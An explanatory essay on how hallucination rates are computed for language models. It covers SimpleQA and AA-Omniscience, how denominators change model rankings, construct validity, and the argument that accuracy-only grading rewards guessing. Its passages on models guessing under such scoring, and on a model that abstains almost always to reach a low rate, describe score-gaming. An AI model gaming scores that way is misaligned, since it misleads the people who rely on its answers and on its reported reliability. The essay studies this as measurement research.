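# Does a hallucination rate measure one property of a language model?

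## What a hallucination rate counts, and what would make it a valid measure

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting, one piece of text at a time, what is likely to come next. When a model makes a plausible claim that is false or unsupported, researchers call it a hallucination. To calculate a hallucination rate, testers give the model a fixed set of questions, mark its answers, and divide the number of wrong or unsupported ones by some total. Developers publish this percentage when they release a model, and readers use it to judge which of two models they can trust more.

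That use assumes that the percentage measures a single property of the model, which may be false. A model can cite a book that doesn't exist, name last year's champion as this year's, misreport a document that the user has just pasted in, or guess at a stranger's birthday, and the same rate can count all of these failures. A single figure describes models fairly if those that often fail in one of these ways also tend to fail in the others. Otherwise, the figure depends on which failures the test happens to include, and two well-designed tests can rank the same models in opposite orders.

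### How an answer becomes a number

The simplest tests use closed-book questions, which the model has to answer from what it learned in training, without documents or web search. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such test, OpenAI's SimpleQA. It has 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, each with a single indisputable answer. One person wrote each question and its answer, a second person answered it independently, and the question stayed only if their answers agreed. The question writers also looked at four responses from OpenAI's models and dropped the question unless at least one was wrong. Because the questions were chosen partly for being ones that models got wrong, a 40% rate on SimpleQA doesn't mean that two in five of a model's everyday statements are false.

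A grader then labels every answer. On SimpleQA the grader is another language model, which is given the answer and the reference answer. Between them, the benchmarks use four labels: correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstained (a), which means the model declined to answer, for example with "I don't know". Each letter stands for that label's share of all questions, and the four shares add up to 100%.

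Wei and colleagues illustrate the labels with a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct and "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect. Telling the user to look it up online counts as an abstention. An answer that names Weghorst and adds that van Dijk may have scored too, "but I am not totally sure", is incorrect, because under SimpleQA's rule any contradiction of the reference answer is an error, even if it is hedged.

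SimpleQA has no label for partly correct answers. Its written rule counts an incomplete answer as not attempted if it doesn't contradict the correct answer. But when people answered 1,000 of the questions as a quality check, the grader marked seven merely incomplete answers as incorrect, such as a year where the question asked for month and year. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on two, and they estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty. These errors affect the result much less than the choice of denominator does.

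### The same answers, three rates

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives SimpleQA results for two of the company's smaller models. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. Its successor, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. OpenAI calls the share of all questions answered wrong the "rate of hallucination".

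Somebody else might want to know how often the model is wrong when it answers, and would divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions attempted. A third person might want to know how often, when the model doesn't give the right answer, it gives a false one instead of saying it can't answer. That person would divide the number of wrong answers by the number of responses that were not correct.

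| Wrong answers divided by | Formula | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| all questions | i / (c + p + i + a) | 75% | 26% |
| attempted questions | i / (c + p + i) | 76% | 54% |
| non-correct responses | i / (p + i + a) | 99% | 33% |

All six percentages accurately describe the same two sets of answers. GPT-5-thinking-mini is wrong more than half the time when it answers, but a reader who saw only the 26% might think it fairly dependable on such questions.

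The two models have almost the same accuracy, so nearly all of the difference between them is in how often they abstain. Out of every hundred questions, o4-mini attempted 99 and GPT-5-thinking-mini attempted 48. In those 51 extra attempts, o4-mini gave 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones, so it still ranks higher on a scoreboard that counts only correct answers. The subtraction is rough because the models may have got different questions right, but o4-mini seems to have been guessing on the extra questions, with about one chance in twenty-five of success.

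The newer model in this pair happens to do better on all three rates, but the rates can rank two models differently. In the original 2024 results, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, got 5.1% of the questions right and 19.6% wrong and left the remaining 75.3% unattempted, while GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong and left 1% unattempted. Over all questions, Haiku hallucinates about a third as often as GPT-4o (20% against 61%), but over attempted questions it hallucinates more often (79% against 61%). Which model is more prone to hallucinate therefore depends on the denominator, and the right denominator depends on the use. A person who takes each answer at face value should care about errors per attempt, while a company worried about the total number of falsehoods it sends out should care about errors per question.

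The tester also partly determines the abstention share. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a page on the research group's runs of a revised SimpleQA, gives the prompt used with each question: "This is a guessing game, not a test." The prompt adds that there is no penalty for being wrong and that a guess is more useful than "I don't know". If a model complies completely, a falls to zero. If p is also zero, the rate over all questions equals the rate over attempted questions, and the rate over non-correct responses is 100% for any model that makes at least one mistake. Such a prompt is sensible in a test of knowledge, but it makes the error rates useless for comparison with a run in which the model was free to decline.

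Longer answers bring further totals into play. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the release, lists the 75% and 26% above under "hallucination rate", and in the same section uses that phrase for the percentage of factual claims that contain an error. For the larger GPT-5-thinking and its predecessor o3, the section offers several comparisons:

- On prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on, GPT-5-thinking's rate of faulty claims is 65% smaller than o3's.
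- On the same prompts, 78% fewer of its responses contain a major error.
- On SimpleQA without the web, the rates are 40% and 46%, a reduction of 13%.

These figures don't contradict each other, because the questions, the tools and the unit of counting all differ. But depending on which figures are compared, GPT-5-thinking hallucinates anywhere from 13% to 78% less than o3. Claim-level rates alone range from 0.8% to 37.7%, depending on the model and the test, in OpenAI's chart of results on three tests of long answers with browsing off. Long answers are also harder to grade. When people checked claims that the grader for the ChatGPT-style prompts had judged, they agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI attributes the disagreement mostly to errors that the grader caught and the people missed. That may well be right, but it leaves no independent standard for checking the grader.

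### What ends up in the numerator

So much for the total. The count of wrong answers is also a mixture, and at least four kinds of failure go into it.

Fabrication means inventing a fact, source or entity that never existed. For example, OpenAI asked a popular chatbot for the title of Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different wrong titles. Kalai is a researcher at the company.

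An outdated fact was true when the training data were written and has since become false. SimpleQA excludes such facts by design. Its question writers had to choose questions whose answers would never change and that could be answered as of the end of 2023, so a model can have very outdated knowledge without losing points.

Another kind of hallucination contradicts a supplied source, as when a summary reverses the finding of the paper it summarises. The output is checked only against that source. Early researchers on text generation used "hallucination" mainly in this sense, and they often separated statements that contradict the source from additions that the source cannot confirm. An addition can be true and still count as a hallucination.

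Guessing instead of abstaining differs from the other kinds of hallucination because it concerns how a model responds when it doesn't know the answer. In OpenAI's example, a model that has no information about someone's birthday and says "September 10" has a one in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" earns zero on most tests. The kinds overlap, since the made-up birthday is both a fabrication and a guess. Guessing is central to the account given by OpenAI's researchers, who argue that models hallucinate because ordinary training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, and that scoreboards should subtract points for confident errors. This is the best reason to expect hallucination to be one property, since a common cause would connect the different kinds. The account fits fabrication well but outdated facts less well, because a model's training data may contain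 no sign that the old answer was doubtful.

Researchers have never agreed on which of these the word should cover. In 2024 Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues audited 103 papers on language processing and surveyed 171 practitioners, and found no agreed definition. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 40% of those practitioners preferred the term "fabrication". The paper also sorts 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, by how they defined the word. 40% defined a hallucination as any factual error, 35% as only a confident factual error, 21% as a departure from a supplied text, and 4% as an inconsistency within the response. Kim, Gal and colleagues also surveyed 24 researchers who had been first author on such a paper, and 23 thought that hallucination should be kept apart from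 uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so.

The count depends on the definition. SimpleQA's grader counts the hedged answer about van Dijk as an error, but Kim and colleagues would leave it out because they don't consider an openly uncertain answer a hallucination.

They also propose classifying errors by asking the question again, either reworded without adding a hint or with other settings. If some version brings out the right answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion", meaning that the model had the information and failed to use it. If no version does, and the model never expresses doubt, the error is a "confabulation", and the information is probably missing or out of reach. They tried this on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. With ten rewordings, 62% of the questions that the models first failed were semantic illusions, 36% were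 confabulations and 2% were cases of expressed uncertainty. When they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4%, expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, and semantic illusions barely changed, at 64%. Part of this shift comes from the labelling rule, under which one expression of doubt in any version is enough to reclassify a question that the model never gets right. Even so, the instruction greatly reduced one type of error and had little effect on the other, which makes it hard to treat their sum as a single quantity.

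### Construct validity

Psychologists have dealt with this kind of problem for a long time. They can't observe extraversion directly, so they infer it from a questionnaire with items about parties and conversations with strangers. They then have to show that the total score reflects extraversion and isn't an artefact of the form. A property that can only be inferred from test results is called a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its makers claim it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl.

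Two of its parts concern agreement between tests. Convergent validity means that tests of the same trait agree. If a questionnaire and the ratings of a person's friends both measure extraversion, they should put a group of people in roughly the same order. Discriminant validity means that the questionnaire also tracks the friends' ratings of extraversion more closely than it tracks an unrelated measure, such as a vocabulary test. Reliability is a weaker requirement, met if the same person would get about the same score next month. A reliable test can still fail to measure what it is meant to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that a benchmark can reproduce its score faithfully while leaving out part of what it is supposed to cover.

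Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating AI systems belongs to the same family of problems, because its concepts are abstract and people dispute their meaning. They say machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from a loose idea to a dataset and a scoring rule without explicitly defining the concept. When two tests then disagree, researchers can't tell whether one of them measures badly or the two measure different things.

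Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. About 78% of these papers defined what they set out to measure, but 48% of the definitions were for something that has many rival definitions or no clear one. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, 35% compared it with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are somewhat imprecise because pairs of reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the general pattern would hold even if many of the papers were coded differently.

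The psychologists' tests carry over fairly directly, with models in place of people. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the models identically, 0 when the rankings are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Hallucination was not among the concepts they studied, but two of their results are relevant to it. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, was closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests, so a benchmark's label is weak evidence of what it measures. And among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Two hallucination benchmarks that both use a language model as grader might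 therefore agree for reasons that have little to do with hallucination.

Desai and colleagues also give the best defence of a mixed score. Doctors rate newborns on the Apgar scale by adding up scores for five signs, and the total can be useful even if the signs don't correlate. A hallucination rate could be a composite of that kind, in which case low correlations between its parts would be no objection. But someone has to choose a composite's weights deliberately. In a hallucination rate, the weights come from whatever mix of questions the benchmark's makers wrote, so SimpleQA, for example, gives outdated facts a weight of zero.

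### What a single property would look like

If models differ in a single underlying tendency to hallucinate, tests of it should rank them in the same order. A model that invents facts less often than other models should also repeat outdated facts and misreport documents less often. This agreement would also have to reflect more than differences in general knowledge, which is hard to show with the rate over all questions. When no answers are partly correct, that rate is i = 100% − c − a, where c is the share of questions answered correctly and a is the share on which the model abstains. For a model like o4-mini, which almost never abstains, i is close to 100% minus accuracy. It would correlate strongly with other tests of knowledge because it mostly measures knowledge. Statistical models that infer hidden traits from many answers can help to separate the tendency to hallucinate from general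 knowledge.

The ranking of models should also stay the same when the models don't change but the test does, such as when the questions are reworded or the same answers are scored differently. The percentages can change as long as the ranking doesn't. The order of Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o, however, depends on whether errors are divided by questions or by attempts. One pair is weak evidence, and a defender of the measure could fairly reply that errors per question and errors per attempt are different quantities with the same name. But the defender would then have to explain which one is the hallucination rate.

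Finally, a remedy that reduces one kind of error should also reduce the others to some extent. Kim and colleagues report a first test of this, using seven published methods that use a model's uncertainty to find and fix its errors. Of the errors they flagged, the methods corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions and 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, but they too corrected semantic illusions more often. Some of the gap follows from how the two kinds of error are defined. The model answers the median semantic illusion correctly in 13% to 17% of rewordings, so any method that produces a new answer will correct some of these errors by chance, whereas a confabulation is by definition a question that the model got wrong in every rewording. Kim and colleagues answer that the methods saw only the original question and that the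 gap also appears for methods that do no rewording. That rules out a leak from the labels into the methods, but semantic illusions are still more likely to be corrected by chance.

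## AA-Omniscience: one set of answers, three rankings

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, calculates three scores from each model's answers to its AA-Omniscience benchmark, and the three scores rank the models differently. If hallucination is a single property, changing only the scoring formula shouldn't reorder the models much.

### Questions, prompt and grader

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 closed-book questions on 42 topics. The topics fall into six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. People wrote SimpleQA's questions, but here a GPT-5 agent does nearly all of the writing, and people only review and validate the results.

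The agent turns facts from authoritative publications into questions with short, exact answers, such as a date, a name or a number. It then rewrites or discards the weak ones. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has more than one right answer, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case from 2020. It dropped a question about the date of the latest change to the Python 3.13 documentation because the answer is a fact about a web page, not about programming. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set hard. As with SimpleQA, the percentages therefore measure performance on difficult questions, not in everyday use. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that questions in GPT-5's wording might favour GPT-5 family models.

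The prompt instructs the model to give just the answer and to be clear if it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". This is nearly the opposite of Epoch AI's "guessing game" prompt, so a model that guesses here goes against its instructions. The prompt doesn't specify the size of the penalty for a wrong answer.

Another model, originally Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades the answers. Jackson and colleagues chose it because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models did. It uses all four labels, including "partly correct", which SimpleQA lacks. For example, if a question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place and the reference answer is 24.8, "25" is partly correct.

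The grader's instructions are lenient about some hedged answers. If a model answers that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been either of two philosophers, the grader counts an abstention. The instructions are strict about version numbers, so "1.5" is incorrect when the reference answer is "1.5.0". An invented court case and a version number missing its last digit therefore get the same label, and no formula based on those labels can distinguish them.

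### Three formulas, two measurements

With c, p, i and a for the correct, partly correct, incorrect and abstained answers, the three scores are:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and a partly correct answer or an abstention scores 0. An index of zero means the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones.

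Any two of these scores determine the third. Write A for accuracy and H for the hallucination rate, both as fractions. The questions that the model didn't answer correctly make up 1 − A of the total, and it answered a fraction H of those wrongly, so wrong answers make up H(1 − A) of all questions. It follows that

net score = 100 × [A − H(1 − A)].

The scoreboard thus has three columns but only two independent measurements. The first is how often the model is right, and the second is how often, when it isn't right, it gives a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none.

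In this formula, the net score also depends less on the hallucination rate as accuracy rises. Cutting the rate by ten percentage points adds 8.4 points to the net score of a model with 16% accuracy, but only 2.1 points at 79% accuracy. Among the strongest models, the net score therefore mostly measures knowledge.

### The launch results

Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models for the launch in November 2025, and the table lists four of them. "High" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. The 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus comes from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The shares of wrong answers and the net scores of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku are calculated from the rounded figures.

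| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | just above 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of the four models, with Haiku far behind. Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate and GPT-5 the highest. Net score ranked them Opus, Grok 4, Haiku, GPT-5. Haiku gave fewer than half as many correct answers as GPT-5 but had a higher net score because it also gave fewer than half as many wrong ones. Opus had the highest net score of all 36 models, and the only others above zero were GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.

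Models can reach a high net score through very different behaviour, so a top rank doesn't show that a model admits ignorance. Artificial Analysis attributed Opus's lead to its low hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took first place with 13 points, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed this mainly to its accuracy, which was 14 points above Grok 4's. By March 2026 the benchmark's results page listed Gemini 3 Pro with a hallucination rate of 91%, which means it hardly ever admitted ignorance.

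On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page for April 2026, a different model led on each score. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest net score (33), GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy (57%), and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate (17%). GPT-5.5's net score was 20, so it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of roughly 86%.

The order also depends on the subject. At launch Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Some of this variation must reflect what each company trained its models on, so it isn't strong evidence against a general tendency to hallucinate. But a different mix of subjects could have produced a different winner.

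There is better evidence that the two underlying measurements are distinct. Jackson and colleagues found that, among models whose size is public, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. A model's general ability, measured by the company's composite of ten other benchmarks, didn't reliably predict a low rate either. So the rate isn't simply another measure of knowledge, which is roughly what discriminant validity requires.

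### A model that refuses everything

A model that declined every question would have an accuracy of 0%, the worst possible, and a hallucination rate of 0%, the best possible. Its net score would be 0, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this would have ranked fourth out of 36. The 33 models below the top three would have scored at least as high by declining every question.

Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation of the net score, but reply that no model behaved this way. The lowest attempt rate was 42% and the next lowest was 65%. They suggest that a future version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full point. Every model that gives wrong answers would then score higher, so fewer would rank below a model that never answers, which would still score zero. The change would not affect the hallucination rate, on which a model that never answers gets a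 perfect score.

Less than a year later, a model came close to following this strategy. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, at 1%. It has about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and the leading models probably have hundreds of times as many. Other models of about its size answered between 1% and 7% of the questions correctly in March. If MiniCPM5-1B is similar, it declined or only partly answered more than nine questions in ten. Such a model gives few false answers but is useless as a source of facts, and readers can't tell from its hallucination rate alone whether it knows a great deal and declines only when it should.

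### Why learning more can raise the rate

The denominator p + i + a counts only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, so each model's rate is based on its own set of failures. At launch, that set contained about 5,000 questions for Claude 4.5 Haiku and about 3,700 for GPT-5.

Learning more answers can raise or lower a model's hallucination rate, depending on whether the model used to abstain on those questions or get them wrong. A model that answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and abstains on 45 has a hallucination rate of 15/60, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it abstained on, it has 70 right, 15 wrong and 15 abstentions, and its rate doubles to 15/30, or 50%, with no additional errors. If it instead learns the answers to ten of the questions it got wrong, its rate falls to 5/50, or 10%.

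As a model's accuracy rises, the denominator of its hallucination rate shrinks to the questions that are hardest for it. A strong model's rate therefore describes its behaviour on very obscure facts, while a weak model's rate also covers many easier ones. The two rates are calculated over different sets of questions, even though both models were given the same test.

The March 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page gives accuracy and hallucination rate for about 250 model configurations. The four in the table are real cases from that page, and their last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

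| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (high) | 56% | 91% | 40% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 50% | 22% | 33 |
| GPT-5 nano (medium) | 16% | 49% | 41% | −25 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 1% | 32% | 32% | −31 |

The hallucination rate is most useful for comparing models with similar accuracy, such as the two Gemini Pro models, because their denominators are nearly the same size. Among the questions it doesn't answer correctly, the newer model gives a wrong answer about half as often as the older one, and its total number of wrong answers is also lower by almost half.

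GPT-5 nano's hallucination rate is within a point of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but it gives nearly twice as many wrong answers. Leaving aside partly correct answers, 72% of its answers are wrong, compared with 29% of Gemini's. A user who can't tell right answers from wrong ones would therefore be misled much more often by GPT-5 nano.

Gemma 3 270M is smaller than MiniCPM5-1B and answers fewer than 1% of questions correctly. When it does answer, it is wrong about 97% of the time. Yet it had the fifth-lowest hallucination rate in the data, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro's. (The page's summary lists two older Claude Opus models at 0%, but those zeros are almost certainly missing values, because neither model has an entry in the data and Claude 4.1 Opus had a rate of 48% at launch.) Small size doesn't guarantee a low rate, since Gemma 3 4B, from the same family, had the highest rate, at 99%.

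A model's hallucination rate also depends on its settings, so any claim about the rate has to specify them. Many models can run with or without a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. In the same data, the reasoning mode lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 93% to 71% and its accuracy by about a point. For GLM-4.6, it raised the rate from 66% to 95% and accuracy from 21% to 27%, with between two and three additional wrong answers for every additional right one.

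Artificial Analysis describes the rate as how often a model answers wrongly when it should have refused or admitted ignorance. The test can't measure this exactly, because it can only check whether an answer matches the reference, not whether the model knows it. A lucky guess counts as correct and drops out of the denominator, so the rate slightly understates how often the model guesses. A wrong answer may also not be a guess. If a model's training data contained a common mistake, the model may repeat it confidently and would have had no reason to abstain.

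### December 2026: 57% or 12%

Scores are now much higher than at launch. On Artificial Analysis' live results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its Max setting has the highest accuracy (79%) and net score (67). Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%, followed by another very small model, LFM3-1.7B, with 8%.

Fable's hallucination rate can be calculated from its other two scores. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so with 79% right and a net score of 67, Fable answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. It failed to give a correct answer on 21% of the questions, so its hallucination rate is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. Because the published scores are whole numbers, the exact rate could be between about 51% and 63%.

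A headline writer could therefore use the same answers to report either that the best model hallucinates 57% of the time or that it gets 12% of very hard questions wrong. The first headline would mislead most readers, who would think that more than half of the model's answers are false.

TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a 91% hallucination rate for that model. The article correctly explains that the rate covers only questions to which the model doesn't know the answer, and adds that the model still tests as the most accurate. But the number is easier to repeat than the condition, and without the condition, readers could mistake the rate for the share of all questions answered wrongly. In the March 2026 data, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning had a hallucination rate of 92% and an accuracy of 54%, so it answered 42% of all questions wrongly, which is a lot but less than half the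 hallucination rate.

The December scores also put an upper limit on Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy. With a hallucination rate of 4%, it answers at most about 4% of all questions wrongly, a third of Fable's share. The three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to versions of Fable, so Carbon's can't be above 64. With so few errors to subtract, its accuracy can't be above about 66%. Compared with Fable at Max, Carbon gives at least 7 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, but also at least 12 fewer right ones. A hospital, where a wrong answer can do serious harm, could reasonably choose a different model from a quiz team.

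The rate also becomes less precise as models become accurate enough for people to rely on. The current version has 3,000 questions, but Fable's 57% is calculated from only about 630 of them, so it has a sampling margin of about four percentage points either way. A model with 95% accuracy would leave only 150 questions in the denominator, and the margin would double to about eight points.

### The October 2026 revision

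Fable's scores come from version 1.1 of the test, which replaced the original in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy to separate the models, along with the 600 it had published with the first version. It also added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. The total fell from 6,000 to 3,000. Most models scored lower on the new version. Artificial Analysis attributes this to the new questions, not to any decline in the models, and warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

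Removing easy questions from the test can lower a model's accuracy and net score without changing its hallucination rate. Suppose a model answers 3,600 of 6,000 questions correctly, gets 1,200 wrong and abstains on 1,200. Its accuracy is 60%, its net score is 40 and its hallucination rate is 50%. Removing 2,000 of the questions it answered correctly leaves 1,600 correct answers out of 4,000, so its accuracy drops to 40% and its net score to 10. The hallucination rate is still 1,200 out of 2,400, or 50%, because its denominator includes only questions the model didn't answer correctly.

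An advantage of conditioning on failure is that adding easy questions to the test doesn't lower a model's hallucination rate, whereas it would lower errors per question or errors per attempt. But the actual revision also added questions and removed some that weaker models had failed, so hallucination rates could change as well.

The change of version makes scores harder to compare over time. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 had the best accuracy, at 67%. Its net score of 43 implies that it got about 24% of the questions wrong and had a hallucination rate of about 73%. In December, Fable 5.2 got about 12% wrong and had a rate of about 57%. The share of wrong answers halved, but the hallucination rate fell by only about a fifth because its denominator also shrank. Since the revision lowered most models' scores, the newer model's gain in accuracy is probably larger than these figures suggest.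 The effect of the new questions on its hallucination rate is harder to estimate.

Artificial Analysis again published some of the questions and kept the rest private. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991, and models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public ones. Training on the public questions should have raised scores on them, so there is no sign that developers had done this. But the comparison dates from the launch of version 1.1, when developers had had hardly any time to train on those questions.

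The correlation does show that the net score is reliable, and repeated runs also agree closely. When Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times each, the standard deviation of the net score was below 0.005. That figure must be on a scale from −1 to 1, because changing one answer moves the published score by more than 0.005. It is equivalent to less than half a point on the published scale of −100 to 100.

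None of this is evidence of validity. The public and private questions share a method of construction, prompt, grader and formula, so results on them would agree equally well if the formula combined two unrelated things. Part of the agreement may also come from how the public questions were chosen, since Jackson and colleagues selected those in the first version so that models' results on them would match results on the full set. Models that range from nearly useless to excellent will also produce a high correlation on almost any pair of similar tests.

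### The designers' case for three numbers

Artificial Analysis has never presented the hallucination rate as sufficient on its own. Like OpenAI's researchers, Jackson and colleagues object mainly to scoreboards that count only correct answers. They still report accuracy, because it shows how much a model has learned and allows comparison with other benchmarks. They report the hallucination rate so that users can see how likely a model is to answer wrongly when it doesn't have the right answer. The net score combines the two for people who need a single figure for choosing a model. They also warn that their grouping of models into more and less reliable ones may not hold on questions of a different difficulty.

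This is a good defence of the scoreboard. A reader who sees the accuracy next to the hallucination rate can work out everything in the tables above, and would not mistake Gemma 3 270M for a trustworthy model. But headlines often give the rate alone, and a reader who sees only that could make this mistake.

Even under this defence, how much a model knows and how readily it answers without knowing are separate, and a single score can only mix them. Hallucination could still be one property, the readiness to answer without knowing. The three rankings would then disagree because only one of them is about hallucination. This view is reasonable, and the weak link between accuracy and the hallucination rate supports it. But the rate measures that readiness imperfectly, because it also depends on which questions a model fails. AA-Omniscience also tests only closed-book recall, so it can't show whether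 models that guess at obscure facts also misreport documents.

Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and hallucination rate separately in its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine benchmarks, and no longer uses the net score there. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10%, and the complement of the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. This weighting also benefits the silent model, which would get the full 5 points for never being wrong. GPT-5 (high), which had 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate at launch, would get about 4.9 points from both parts together.

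## The open-rubric experiment: telling a model what a wrong answer costs

The AA-Omniscience prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but not by how much. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put the exact penalty for an error into the prompt and measured how the models' scores changed. The paper, published in *Nature*, revises the preprint in which OpenAI argued in September 2025 that ordinary tests reward guessing. Three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech.

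A question is "open rubric" if the prompt explains how the examiner will score errors and abstentions, and "closed rubric" if it doesn't. If a model's hallucination rate describes the model alone, adding a sentence about scoring to the prompt shouldn't change the rate much.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. Each made up a different answer, such as "Perfect Guard Group Buy", instead of answering "I don't know". Guessing is the best strategy under accuracy scoring because a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

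If a grader gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention, and some answer must be right, then at least one answer has a positive probability of earning the point. Giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the test-taker is. If two models know the same facts, the one that guesses when unsure will therefore tend to rank above the one that abstains, and a developer who chooses between versions by accuracy will tend to choose the guesser.

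To see how common such scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in June 2025. Nine mark each item right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They include GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). The exception is WildBench, where a language model rates replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a hallucination on WildBench too.

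Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues argue that calibration error can't substitute for a hallucination rate. If a model attaches 0% confidence to every answer, its calibration error is zero when all the answers are wrong and the worst possible when they are all right.

The survey covers only nine benchmarks, chosen for their influence. One of them, IFEval, checks whether a text obeys instructions such as using no commas, which leaves little room for guessing at facts. HELM, the project behind one of the leaderboards, also contains hundreds of less prominent tests, and "I don't know" is the correct answer in some of them. The pattern among the headline tests is still clear enough, but the survey can't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from this incentive. That would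 require comparing models trained under different penalties.

### The break-even probability

Penalising errors changes the best strategy. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. If the model has probability q of being right, answering earns on average

q − λ(1 − q).

This is positive when q(1 + λ) is greater than λ, so answering pays only if

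q > λ/(1 + λ) = t.

| Penalty λ | Threshold t | When answering pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | always |
| 1 | 0.5 | when the answer is more likely right than wrong |
| 3 | 0.75 | when it has better than three chances in four |
| 9 | 0.9 | when it has better than nine chances in ten |

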